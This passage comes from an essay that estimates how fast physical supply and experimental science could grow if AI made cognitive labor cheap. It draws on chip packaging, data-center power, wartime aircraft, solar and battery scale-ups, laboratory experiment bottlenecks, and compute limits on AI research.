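| 2026 (expected) | 100,000 | 30,000 | 1.4-fold |

Capacity grew very fast while it was small, but the yearly increase has stayed close to 30,000 since 2025, which looks more like linear growth than exponential growth. These figures are rough, and a TSMC vice president was somewhat more optimistic in August 2026. Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS": ABF Substrate Shortage May Be Second Only to Memory* (2026) reports that he described capacity as doubling in each of three consecutive years and saw the shortage easing. A month earlier, however, Wei had told analysts that packaging was so tight it was limiting his customers' growth. The vice president expected the next shortages to be in memory and in substrates, the layered boards that hold the finished chips.

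Sales of high-bandwidth memory rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, though sales reflect price as well as quantity. Part of the growth came from memory makers switching plants from ordinary memory for phones and computers, so buyers of ordinary memory have had to pay more. TSMC's executives named rising component prices as one reason for weak consumer demand.

Shortages affected prices very differently across the industry. Wei was openly jealous of a memory company with a gross margin of 86 percent, meaning it sold its products for about seven times what they cost to make. TSMC's margin was 68 percent, or about three times cost. Wei said customers could not survive if he suddenly charged four or five times as much, so TSMC rations its scarce wafers instead. Customers therefore cannot judge how scarce advanced chips are from their price alone.

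High profits attract investment. TSMC spent about 40 billion dollars on plants and equipment in 2025, according to SemiWiki. It first set a budget of 52 to 56 billion for 2026, then raised it in July to 60 to 64 billion. By October it had nearly 25 projects under construction worldwide, according to a report on its next earnings call (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). But this investment will not produce many chips for years. Wei told investors in April 2026 that a chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring into mass production, Focus Taiwan reported. TSMC estimates that a new generation of chips takes five to seven years from developing the technology to high-volume production.

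Abundant cognitive labor could shorten the move to mass production more than it shortens construction. Bringing a factory into mass production mostly means finding out why some chips fail and adjusting hundreds of production steps, which a large team of AI engineers might do much faster. However, each batch takes three months, so engineers who had to see the finished chips before making the next change could try only four to eight changes in a row in one or two years. They avoid much of this wait by testing individual steps and running many batches at once, but some faults show up only in the finished chips. Construction time goes mostly to pouring concrete, installing pipes and waiting for machines.

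TSMC says it doesn't expect a shortage of chip-making machines to hold up its plans, because it works with suppliers well in advance. This is reassuring about its current plans, but it is little evidence that suppliers could keep up if TSMC suddenly decided to build three times as much. An analyst on the July call mentioned that ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, had just announced an expansion for 2028, about two years away.

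Some of the delay is deliberate, because a chip factory that opens just as demand falls can lose billions of dollars. Wei therefore discounts what customers tell him they will need. He believes each customer is truthful, but "all the truth together is not a truth", since they cannot all win the same market. TSMC staff also check the progress of customers' data centers to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. Many more analysts might improve the forecasts, but demand would still be uncertain.

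### Data centers and their power supply

AI data centers have gone up quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used satellite images and permits to track 13 large American sites. It found or projected that they would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, enough electricity for about a million US homes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months, faster than its power capacity because the chips have also improved.

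The shortest times deserve some caution because they began as company projections. The developer of Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee that SpaceX now owns, planned to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, by February 2026. In April, the site had computing power equal to about 560,000 H100 chips, roughly half of what Epoch AI expected it to have by July. The project is a few months late, though still very fast for its size.

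Data centers are easier to build quickly than chip factories because they consist of many similar halls, which builders can work on all at once and open as each is ready. Once a building has a roof, Epoch AI assumes that fitting it out takes about 150 days. Spending more also speeds construction, and developers will pay heavily to save a month because they lose a great deal of money when chips sit idle. A site costs about 44 billion dollars per gigawatt of server power, including 30 billion for computing hardware. Better planning might help crews avoid mistakes and waiting, but the builders of the fastest sites have probably made many of those improvements already.

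Electricity supply has been harder to expand. Developers face queues to connect to the grid, so some are building their own power plants. Amazon and Meta are building large gas plants next to their data centers, according to Latitude Media. This shifts the bottleneck to turbine manufacturing, because GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make nearly all large gas turbines.

In 2025, a large gas turbine ordered that year would typically arrive around 2029 or 2030, and the cost of a complete gas plant in the United States had roughly doubled within a few years. Turbine makers expanded cautiously. GE Vernova planned to raise its yearly output to about 20 gigawatts in 2026 and 24 gigawatts in 2028, an increase of about 10 percent a year. Its managers had good reason to hesitate, because US power companies had added nearly 60 gigawatts of capacity in 2002, mostly gas, and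 then orders collapsed and turbine factories sat idle.

Large transformers, which raise or lower the voltage of electricity, had similar delays. US buyers waited two to three years for one in 2025 and paid about 75% more than in 2019. Manufacturers design many of these machines for a single customer, and skilled workers wind the coils largely by hand. AI could take over the design work, but it would need robots to wind the coils. It could also help utilities agree on standard models, which would let factories build many identical units.

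The same is true of electricians, whose apprenticeship in the United States usually lasts four or five years. Data center developers could not wait for new ones to train, so they have paid more to hire electricians away from other building projects. An AI system that guided less experienced workers through a job might allow more work to be done with the electricians available, though someone with a license would often still have to approve the result.

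Diversion also explains how AI could grow so fast in an economy that grows by about 2 percent a year. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. The rest of the economy could supply an industry of that size with steel, workers and savings. If the share doubled every year, however, in a little over three years it would equal everything the country now invests in structures, equipment and housing. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies would soon exceed the cash from their operations, and that they would then have to borrow or raise money for part of it.

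Power would run short on a similar schedule. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers can draw about 20 gigawatts. If that doubled every year, it would rise by about 80 gigawatts in the third year. The United States added about 50 gigawatts of generating capacity of all kinds in 2024. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit computing growth.

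### American aircraft in the Second World War

The best-known expansion of physical production is that of US aircraft in World War II, which had the full support of a government that cared little about cost. US factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output grew 16-fold in four years, or doubled every year on average. But growth slowed each year, from 3.2-fold in 1941 to 1.1-fold in 1944. Growth in the total weight of aircraft produced slowed less, because factories were switching from small trainers to heavy bombers.

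Much of this growth came from diverting resources from civilian production. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and car companies moved their workers, machine tools and suppliers to war production. At the peak, military spending was about two fifths of national output. The country also built many new plants, mostly with public money, but it could equip and staff them so quickly only because civilians went without other things.

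Ford began building its bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941. The plant was producing bombers by the autumn of 1942, but it delivered only a few dozen that year and did not reach a rate of about one an hour until 1944. Ford's engineers had to turn another company's drawings into tools for mass production, the air force kept changing the design, and Ford had trouble finding, housing and training workers. These problems delayed production more than constructing the building did.

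Abundant cognitive labor would have helped a good deal at Willow Run. AI engineers could have redrawn the plans in days, revised the tooling after each change, and coached new workers on the line. They would have helped much less with cutting the heavy steel dies or housing tens of thousands of people in the countryside. The case suggests that abundant cognitive labor could take many months off the start-up of a complicated factory, but not that the factory could start up in weeks.

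### Solar panels and electric cars

Solar power has grown for much longer than wartime aircraft production did, and with little existing industrial capacity to divert from other uses. The world installed about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2010 and about 600 gigawatts in 2024, average growth of 29 percent a year. Most of the panels came from new factories in China. Their price fell by roughly 90 percent over the 2010s as manufacturers gained experience, so much of the demand came from lower prices that the growth in supply had itself produced.

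The solar industry did run into one severe shortage of materials. The price of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, rose from about 10 dollars a kilogram in late 2020 to nearly 40 in the middle of 2022. Producers responded by building so many new plants that the price was below 10 dollars again by 2024. Many firms already knew how to purify silicon, but buyers had to wait about two years for the plants.

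Sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from about 3 million in 2020 to 17 million in 2024, about 54 percent a year. This was faster than solar, but more of the growth came from diverting existing capacity. Total car sales worldwide hardly exceeded their pre-pandemic level, so electric cars mostly replaced gasoline ones. Manufacturers could reuse body shops, paint shops, suppliers and dealers, and many converted existing plants, but they could not get the batteries by conversion.

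Lithium, which the batteries require, became scarce almost at once, and its price in China rose more than tenfold between 2020 and late 2022. Even so, mines increased their output by only about 30 percent a year, roughly tripling it over those four years of rapid car sales. The price then fell most of the way back. AI geologists might find deposits sooner and design better ways to extract the metal, but crews would still have to dig mines or, in some deserts, wait more than a year for brine to evaporate in ponds. Newer extraction methods avoid the ponds but need more equipment.

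### A car factory in 168 days

Tesla's Shanghai factory, a common example of fast construction, took 168 days to build, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars to customers that December. Three years later the plant was making about 700,000 cars a year.

Before it built cars in Shanghai, Tesla had already solved most of the difficult problems in California. It began making the same model there in 2017 and spent about a year trying to reach its target of 5,000 cars a week. Much of the automation did not work and had to be removed or redesigned. In Shanghai, Tesla could copy the methods that had worked. This supports the argument that replication is easier than invention, which is encouraging for an economy that mostly needs more copies of existing factories. Engineers who never tire might also shorten the first attempt, where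 Tesla lost the most time.

But the factory was one project in a very large industrial country. Tesla could hire experienced crews, buy machines that other plants had made, and count on local officials who wanted the project to succeed. China could not have built all its factories at that speed at the same time. The 168 days are good evidence of how fast construction can go when every input is on hand, but weak evidence of how fast a whole economy can supply those inputs. Binder's assumption that a building takes about a year leaves some room for slower construction across an economy.

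### How fast supply could grow at first

The table compares the cases by growth in physical quantities, so it leaves out improvements in what each chip can do.

| What grew | Period | Average growth a year | Where the growth came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's AI chips | 2022–2024 | 120% | Diverted silicon, new packaging lines |
| US military aircraft | 1940–1944 | 100% | Diverted workers and plants, new plants |
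| Advanced packaging | 2023–2026 | 90% | New lines, from a small base |
| Electric cars | 2020–2024 | 54% | Converted car plants, new battery plants |
| Lithium | 2020–2024 | 30% | New and expanded mines |
| Solar panels | 2010–2024 | 29% | New factories |
| GE Vernova's gas turbines | 2026–2028 (planned) | 10% | Expansion of existing plants |

Supply has doubled in a year only when the product had high priority and either started from very low output or could take capacity from the rest of the economy. That pace lasted two or three years. Growth has been closer to 30 percent a year where it depended mainly on new plants and mines, and about 10 percent for heavy equipment made by a few cautious firms. A reasonable range for supply growth under strong demand is 10 to 50 percent a year once there is no more capacity to divert. The middle of that range is probably too high for a typical input,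 because industries that failed to expand rarely become famous and so are underrepresented in these examples.

There are also reasons to think an economy with cheap labor could increase supply faster. Shortages of skilled people slowed nearly every one of these expansions. Many suppliers also held back because they feared demand would not last. Demand for turbines, for example, did not last in the 2000s. If AI made it obvious that the world would need far more of everything for a decade, suppliers might build much more boldly. If robots were available, construction could continue through the night. AI systems could improve designs and start-up procedures almost immediately, but replacing the electricians and coil winders would have to wait for robots.

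Binder's transition at first requires utilities to grow 17 percent a year, a rate that single industries have reached before. It later requires 35 percent, which means a whole energy system would have to expand slightly faster than solar panels did, while the industries that supply it expanded too. In the first few years after labor became cheap, output of a few favored products could therefore double annually, but the whole physical economy seems more likely to grow 10 to 20 percent a year than 30.

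Chip supply would respond more slowly than almost anything else. At present speeds, a factory that TSMC started on the day labor became cheap would reach mass production three to five years later. Until then, AI developers would depend on factories already built or planned, better chip designs, and whatever production capacity they could still divert from phones and laptops.

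## When can thinking replace laboratory experiments?

A chip engineer who changes a production step may wait three months to see whether the finished chips work. Having more engineers would not shorten the wait. In much of science, researchers likewise think of something to try, try it, and wait for the result. Abundant cognitive labor would speed up the thinking, but progress would then depend on how many experiments the work requires and how long each one takes.

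### What an experiment supplies

Reasoning shows what follows from known facts, but theories that contradict each other often fit all the known facts equally well. An experiment adds a fact that some of them do not fit. Particle physics needs experiments because the laws themselves are in doubt. Medicine needs them because, although scientists know the relevant physical laws, nobody can calculate from them what a new molecule will do among the billions of others in a living cell. Kazimi (2026), in *Evolving Drug Discovery*, recalls that when Andy Grove of Intel wanted drug research to learn from the rapid progress of chips, the chemist Derek Lowe replied that biology is the product of billions of years of evolution and that nobody built it from the ground up according to rules they understood.

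Thinking can still greatly reduce the number of experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and that the compounds do not interfere with one another. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. A cleverer researcher puts 500 of them in one dish and eliminates half the candidates by seeing whether the bacteria die. Halving the remaining candidates with each test finds the compound in ten tests. No amount of intelligence could do it reliably in nine, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Background knowledge helps by shortening the list. If theory left only 16 plausible compounds, four tests would be enough. But a shortened list helps only if the right answer is on it, and some of the most valuable experiments gave answers that nobody had listed. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because a mold got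 into a dish he was using for something else.

The researcher can also shorten the search without changing the number of dishes. If the researcher waits for each result before preparing the next dish, and each test takes a day, the search takes ten days. Instead, the researcher can number the compounds in binary, assign one digit to each dish, and add every compound with a 1 in that digit. All ten dishes can then run on the same day, and the pattern of dead and living bacteria gives the compound's number. The search cannot take less than a day, because the bacteria need a night to grow.

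More thinking can reduce the need for experiments in four ways, each with its own limits: choosing better experiments, learning more from each one, simulating some of them, and running many in parallel.

### Better experiments and automated laboratories

Researchers can measure the gain from choosing experiments well in automated laboratories, where a program picks an experiment, robots carry it out, and the program uses the result to pick the next one. *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, a 2025 review, collected comparisons between such programs and simpler strategies, such as choosing at random. The median program reached the same result with a sixth as many experiments. The advantage tended to grow with the number of ingredients or settings to adjust, because a blind search then has far more combinations to try. Human experts also do better than chance, so the gain over ordinary laboratory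 practice is probably smaller.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated biology laboratories, announced a larger trial. GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots mixed and measured them. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost about 40 percent less to make than with the best earlier method. The model found the recipe through testing rather than by reasoning alone, and robots made that many tests affordable.

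Better design can also remove some of the waiting in today's experiments, so that laboratories learn more from each run. Many automated chemistry systems pump ingredients through thin tubes and wait for the reaction to settle before measuring it. In 2025, a group at North Carolina State University instead varied the mixture continuously and took a reading every half second, which produced at least ten times as much data in the same time.

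Old data may also hold undiscovered results. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI systems doing research to reanalyze existing data, and to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing and analyzing the most useful new experiments. But analysis cannot recover details that nobody recorded. Amodei, who once measured proteins in bulk as a biologist, notes that such measurements often leave out which cells the proteins were in, which part of the cell, and at what stage of its life. Much of what experienced people know is also unwritten, as Ramani and Wang argue, and this probably includes the skill of getting a difficult experiment to work.

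### Simulations and their failures

A simulation replaces an experiment with a calculation. Car makers crash thousands of virtual cars for every real one, because the way steel bends is well understood and doesn't take too much computing power to simulate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace many experiments in biochemistry, materials science and robotics as well.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known success in replacing laboratory experiments with computation. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and measuring just one in the laboratory can take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. A field without such an archive first has to run the experiments to build one.

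A calculation can also be correct for the object it assumes but not for the real one. In summer 2023, a Korean team announced that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Within days, other physicists' calculations found features in it that superconductors often have. Laboratories then made the material, found no superconductivity, and traced the signs the team had reported to impurities. The calculations had assumed an orderly crystal structure that the actual samples lacked.

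Much the same thing happened later that year at the A-Lab in Berkeley, an automated laboratory for new materials. Its developers announced that in 17 days it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 that computers had predicted. Other chemists reviewed the data and argued that the lab's software had misidentified the products and that none of them was new. In about two thirds of the cases, they thought, the prediction assumed an orderly arrangement of atoms, but the robots had made a disordered material that chemists already knew.

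OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not make a model more useful in practice.

### AI-designed proteins

Protein design shows how much computation can accomplish when a quick laboratory test follows it. The usual goal is a small protein that binds to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models could design such proteins with reasoning and ordinary code.

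凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of binding proteins for five targets, and specialized models filled in the amino acids and selected the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (about 11 percent) bound to their targets, with at least one success for every target. In a second experiment, the AI redesigned the loops that six small antibodies use to bind their targets, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. This problem is easier because the starting antibodies already work.

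Specialized models do better at the first task. RFdiffusion, a widely used design model, had a hit rate of 19 percent in its original paper. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026), the research organization Biohub achieved hit rates of 36 to 88 percent for small binding proteins and 15 to 29 percent for antibody-based formats. Biohub also says the computer search took days instead of months. The hit rates are only roughly comparable, because some targets are much easier than others.

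At an 11 percent hit rate, a laboratory has to test about 26 designs to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At 36 percent it has to test seven, and at 88 percent only two. A higher hit rate saves money but little time, because a laboratory can test 26 designs side by side almost as fast as two. The laboratory also still has to run the test to find out which designs work. The developers of BoltzGen, another design model, relied on several academic and industry laboratories to check its proteins, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen*.

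Binding is also only an early step toward a medicine. Kazimi, whose company Nimbus Therapeutics uses AI throughout its research, reports that one team built a custom model in nine days to fix a compound's safety problem. He also reports that AI agents rewrote a large body of software in about a week instead of months. He has a commercial interest in these tools, but he warns that every result "still has to survive contact with the bench and the clinic." Discovery typically takes the first four years of a program that lasts a decade or more. If discovery took no time, a ten-year program would still last six years, mostly because of human trials.

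### Waiting for results

Consider a five-year project in which 40 percent of the time, or two years, goes to waiting for results. If thinking became infinitely fast, the other three years would vanish and the project would take two years, which is 2.5 times as fast. The general rule is

speedup = 1/(w + (1−w)/k),

where w is the share of time spent waiting and k is how many times faster everything else becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after an engineer who used it to show how the slow part of a program limits a faster computer. Most of the gain comes early. Thinking ten times as fast already makes the project 2.2 times as fast, and going from ten times to infinity adds very little.

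The example counts all the time not spent waiting as thinking. If a fifth of the project were spent handling samples and equipment, infinitely fast thinking would make it only 1.7 times as fast until robots could do that part. But a well-chosen experiment can make a later one unnecessary. If the researchers in the original example needed half as many rounds, they would wait one year instead of two, and infinitely fast thinking would make the project five times as fast.

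The minimum wait for an experiment depends on what is being studied. A colony of bacteria grows overnight, while a mouse takes more than two months from conception to breeding age. Power plant steel has to hold its shape under heat and stress for 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years. To avoid waiting that long, engineers test the steel at higher temperatures, where it deforms faster, and extrapolate. But the greater heat may cause changes that would never occur in normal use, and a short test may miss damage that develops slowly.

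Researchers can also shorten a sequence of experiments by running more of them in parallel. Suppose a project needs five experiments in a row, each with three possible results, and each result determines what to try next. If researchers planned every possible follow-up in advance and ran them all at once, they would need 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 experiments instead of five, but would wait for only one round. When planning and robots are cheap, the limit can therefore become money instead of time. The method fails if one experiment needs the physical product of another, such as a new breed of mouse, or if a result is something nobody foresaw. Each extra round also roughly triples the number of experiments.

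Waiting for results doesn't necessarily reduce the number of discoveries, either. If a field starts a thousand two-year projects every year, it gets no results for two years and then a thousand a year. The delay matters most when each discovery depends on the one before.

### A formula for research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much the whole research system would gain. They treat total research effort as

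R = C^0.7 × P^0.3.

C is cognitive labor, and P is physical labor and equipment, both as multiples of today's level. The exponent 0.7 is the cognitive share, based on the share of US research spending that goes to labor. If cognitive labor rises a thousandfold and nothing else changes, research effort rises 1,000^0.7, or about 126 times.

Progress does not speed up as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise R to the power 0.75 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, which reduces the gain to about 38 times. They also assume that ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling of the level of technology makes further progress about five times slower for the same effort. They calculate that making a century's worth of progress in a decade would require about 600 times the research effort by the end of the decade. With laboratories held fixed, cognitive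 labor would have to grow about ten-thousandfold. They expect it to grow much more than that. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research labor grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research labor.

The formula is Cobb-Douglas, so it assumes a σ of 1 between thinking and everything else. If σ is 0.5, research effort becomes

R = 1/(0.7/C + 0.3/P),

and a thousandfold rise in cognitive labor multiplies it by only about 3.3. A ten-million-fold rise would do no better. The formula is now Amdahl's law for a project that spends 30 percent of its time waiting. After the allowance for duplication, progress would speed up about 2.5 times, far short of a century in a decade. The table shows research effort for other values of σ, and what happens if laboratories and their equipment also grow tenfold.

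| σ | Cognitive labor ×1,000 | Cognitive labor ×1,000 and laboratories ×10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 86 |
| 0.9 | 69 | 190 |
| 1 | 126 | 250 |

Investment in laboratories is far more valuable when thinking is a poor substitute for experiments. Past surges in demand suggest that the stock of equipment could grow by 10 to 50 percent a year. A tenfold increase would take about 24 years at the low end of that range and six years at the high end. However, research is a small part of the economy, so it could divert some equipment and workers from other uses, as AI developers did with chips.

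The cognitive share is also uncertain. Research payrolls include technicians who work mainly at the bench, which suggests a share below 0.7. With a share of 0.5, the thousandfold rise multiplies research effort by 32 at σ = 1 and by 2 at σ = 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the share could instead be above 0.7, because AI might do some of the work that laboratories now pay for as equipment or services.

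A footnote in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, based on a suggestion by the economist Philip Trammell, comes closer to modeling the problem of waiting. In this scenario, additional researchers first take on the work that is easiest to do in parallel, until almost everything left has to wait for some earlier result. If progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort, a ten-million-fold increase in effort speeds it up about 13 times, even without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that a century of progress in a decade would then no longer be a clear conclusion, though they still consider it more likely than not.

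### Amodei's forecast for biology

In his October 2024 essay, Amodei expected what he called the marginal returns to intelligence to be high in biology. He predicted that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He had in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new methods. He agreed that AI used only as a tool for analyzing data could not make up for bad data.

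Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, have driven more than half of the progress in biology. Most of them are ways of measuring living things or intervening in them precisely. He believes that more talent could produce at least ten times as many. A tiny group of researchers makes most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the successful projects were small and had little support, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier.

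CRISPR, now the standard gene-editing tool, is Amodei's main example of such a delay. Bacteria use it as an immune system, and he notes that people had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The history supports him only in part. In 1987, researchers noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA but didn't know what they did. In 2005, several groups compared the DNA between the repeats with existing databases and found that it matched viruses. A large number of tireless analysts might well have found this as soon as the databases held enough viral DNA. Researchers then needed experiments to confirm that the repeats protected bacteria and to turn the system into a tool. These experiments took much less than 25 years, so better thinking could probably have avoided a good part of the delay.

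Amodei does not expect a hundredfold acceleration and is very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, however, because many discoveries do not depend on one another and researchers could pursue them at the same time.

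The forecast therefore depends on the longest chain of discoveries in which each needs the one before. If each discovery takes at least a year of experiments, a chain can include at most ten discoveries in ten years, however many chains run in parallel. Amodei thinks most discoveries are independent, and his experience as a biologist gives that view some weight, but he doesn't count how many depend on one another in sequence. A new drug for an unfamiliar disease might need a way to measure the disease, then an animal model, then a target and then a molecule. That chain would fit within ten years if each step went well, but a century of biology probably contains longer ones.

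### Bottlenecks in automated research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, takes up Amodei's phrase and tries to calculate these returns. Jones also co-wrote the model of automated invention that Clancy used to argue against Besiroglu. His new model describes a laboratory with a fixed budget and many tasks. People do some of the tasks and machines do the rest. Machines here include microscopes and buildings as well as computers. About a third of research spending goes to machines and other non-labor inputs.

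If the tasks that account for a share a of spending become free, the pace of research rises by a factor of

(1/(1−a))^(1/(1−σ)).

The exponent is the same as in the task models where freed workers move to other tasks. Here the laboratory shifts the money it saves to the tasks that are still slow. Jones often sets σ at 0.5, which makes the exponent 2.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Pace of research |
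|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | ×1.44 |
| All machine tasks | ×2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | ×4 |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | ×9 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | ×225 |

A tenfold acceleration thus requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that human researchers do now, however well it does them. If AI does 80 percent of the tasks, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are today to reach that acceleration. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does each one.

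The last row of the table makes automated research look easier than it is, because in that row microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings become infinitely productive too. If AI instead takes over 90 percent of human tasks but improves only the machines that make up half of laboratories' current machine spending, the same formula gives 18 times the present pace, not 225. Jones also holds prices fixed. This is reasonable for one laboratory buying more microscopes, but if every laboratory wanted more at once, microscope makers would have to expand first.

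Jones's evidence for a σ of 0.5 is a 2019 study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how team members contribute to their team's results in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found strong complementarity in all of them, with a median σ of about 0.5. But this measures how far a strong colleague can make up for a weak one, not how far thinking can make up for experiments. Jones also argues from history that although a computer can do in a minute an economist's calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate. He says much the same of AlphaFold and drug design.

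These examples show convincingly that speeding up one narrow task does little, but they are weaker evidence about a system that can also redesign research around whatever is still slow. Laboratories chose their present methods when scientists were expensive, just as factories chose their machines when workers were expensive. If researchers can halve the number of experiments by planning better, or use simple cell cultures where they once needed mice, σ will be higher over a decade than over a year. σ is likely to stay lowest where experiments are already well chosen and slow for physical reasons.

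### The comparison with mathematics

If the need for experiments is what holds research back, AI should speed up fields without laboratories the most. In 2025, Benjamin Jones predicted that very capable AI could enormously speed up pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, but might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly.

Mathematics has since accelerated. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that djbinder published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and more than 65 times the average pace of those 34 years. Counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases, made up only a fifth of the AI results among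 the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

No experimental field has made comparable progress in six months. In protein design, one of the most computational parts of biology, AI has raised hit rates and cut months of computer work to days, but researchers still test each design in a laboratory.

The comparison is only suggestive, however, because mathematics also differs from biology in that proofs are easy to check. A program can verify a formal proof, often within minutes, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts, discard the failures, and learn from the successes. Its developers can also train it on as many such problems as they like. If quick checking is the main reason for AI's success in mathematics, AI might make slow progress even in fields that need no laboratory, such as moral philosophy, where no program can check who is right.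 It might also do well in experimental fields with fast and unambiguous tests. Protein binding has such a test, which may partly explain why AI has done better there than in most of biology. AI research has quick tests too, though its experiments need a lot of computing power.

The available evidence also differs by field. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, which has few unexplained observations to work from. They also find that AI helps more with designing things than with deciding which questions to ask. A single speedup estimate for all of science would hide most of this variation.

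Researchers disagree about how uneven progress would affect the economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the average pace matters, so a century of progress could arrive in a decade even if medicine and particle physics stood still. Benjamin Jones in effect replies with Baumol's argument that the fields that advance slowly hold back the economy. He calls the problem a "double bottleneck" because bottlenecks also slow research within each field.

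Each view is right about a different period. Suppose two halves of the economy each grow at 1 percent a year, and faster research then raises growth in one half to 10 percent. Total growth is at first 5.5 percent, the average of the two. But as the fast half's products become cheaper, its share of spending falls. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the halves is 0.5 and no workers or machines move, total growth falls to 3.6 percent after ten years and 1.6 percent after thirty. The decline would be slower if workers moved to the slow half, or if discoveries in the fast fields helped the slow ones, for example if better mathematics made it possible to simulate something that laboratories now have to test.

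## Does AI research run short of computing power for experiments?

AI research is a good test of whether cheap cognitive labor can speed up a field as long as experiments are quick. Cognitive labor is getting cheap there first, since AI systems already write most of the code at leading developers, and the main scarce input, computing power, has a market price. To test an idea for training models better, researchers have to train a model, usually a small one. Experimental compute is the computing power developers use for these trials, rather than for final training or serving users.

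Most research computing goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing for experiments in 2024 and 10 percent for the final training of released models. They list similar ratios for Chinese developers. Another estimate in their paper puts research staff at about a third of the cost of developing a model, leaving roughly two thirds for computing.

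AI systems that do research also need chips, which could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. No developer has published the share itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether these systems are already crowding out experiments.

### Two answers from the same four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the most direct attempt to measure how well labor can replace research computing. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's computing per employee with the ratio of wages to chip rental prices. As in the factory studies, a strong response to prices means a high elasticity of substitution (σ).

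The first version of the estimate uses labor and raw computing power as the two inputs and finds a σ of 2.58. At that value, when the price of computing halves relative to wages, a developer uses six times as much computing per employee and so spends three times as much on it per dollar of wages. Labor and computing would then be strong substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would put no upper limit on research.

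In the second version, the inputs are labor and the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments doesn't increase research output.

The two results differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing power becomes half as expensive while the largest training run grows tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. As computing got cheaper, developers spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But if large experiments are what matter, that growing share went to something that was getting more expensive, which happens when buyers cannot do without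 it.

The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu assumed, rather than observed, that research computing was always a third of training computing, a ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies adjust it. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments used nine times as much computing as final training, probably because the reported training spending included many trial runs.

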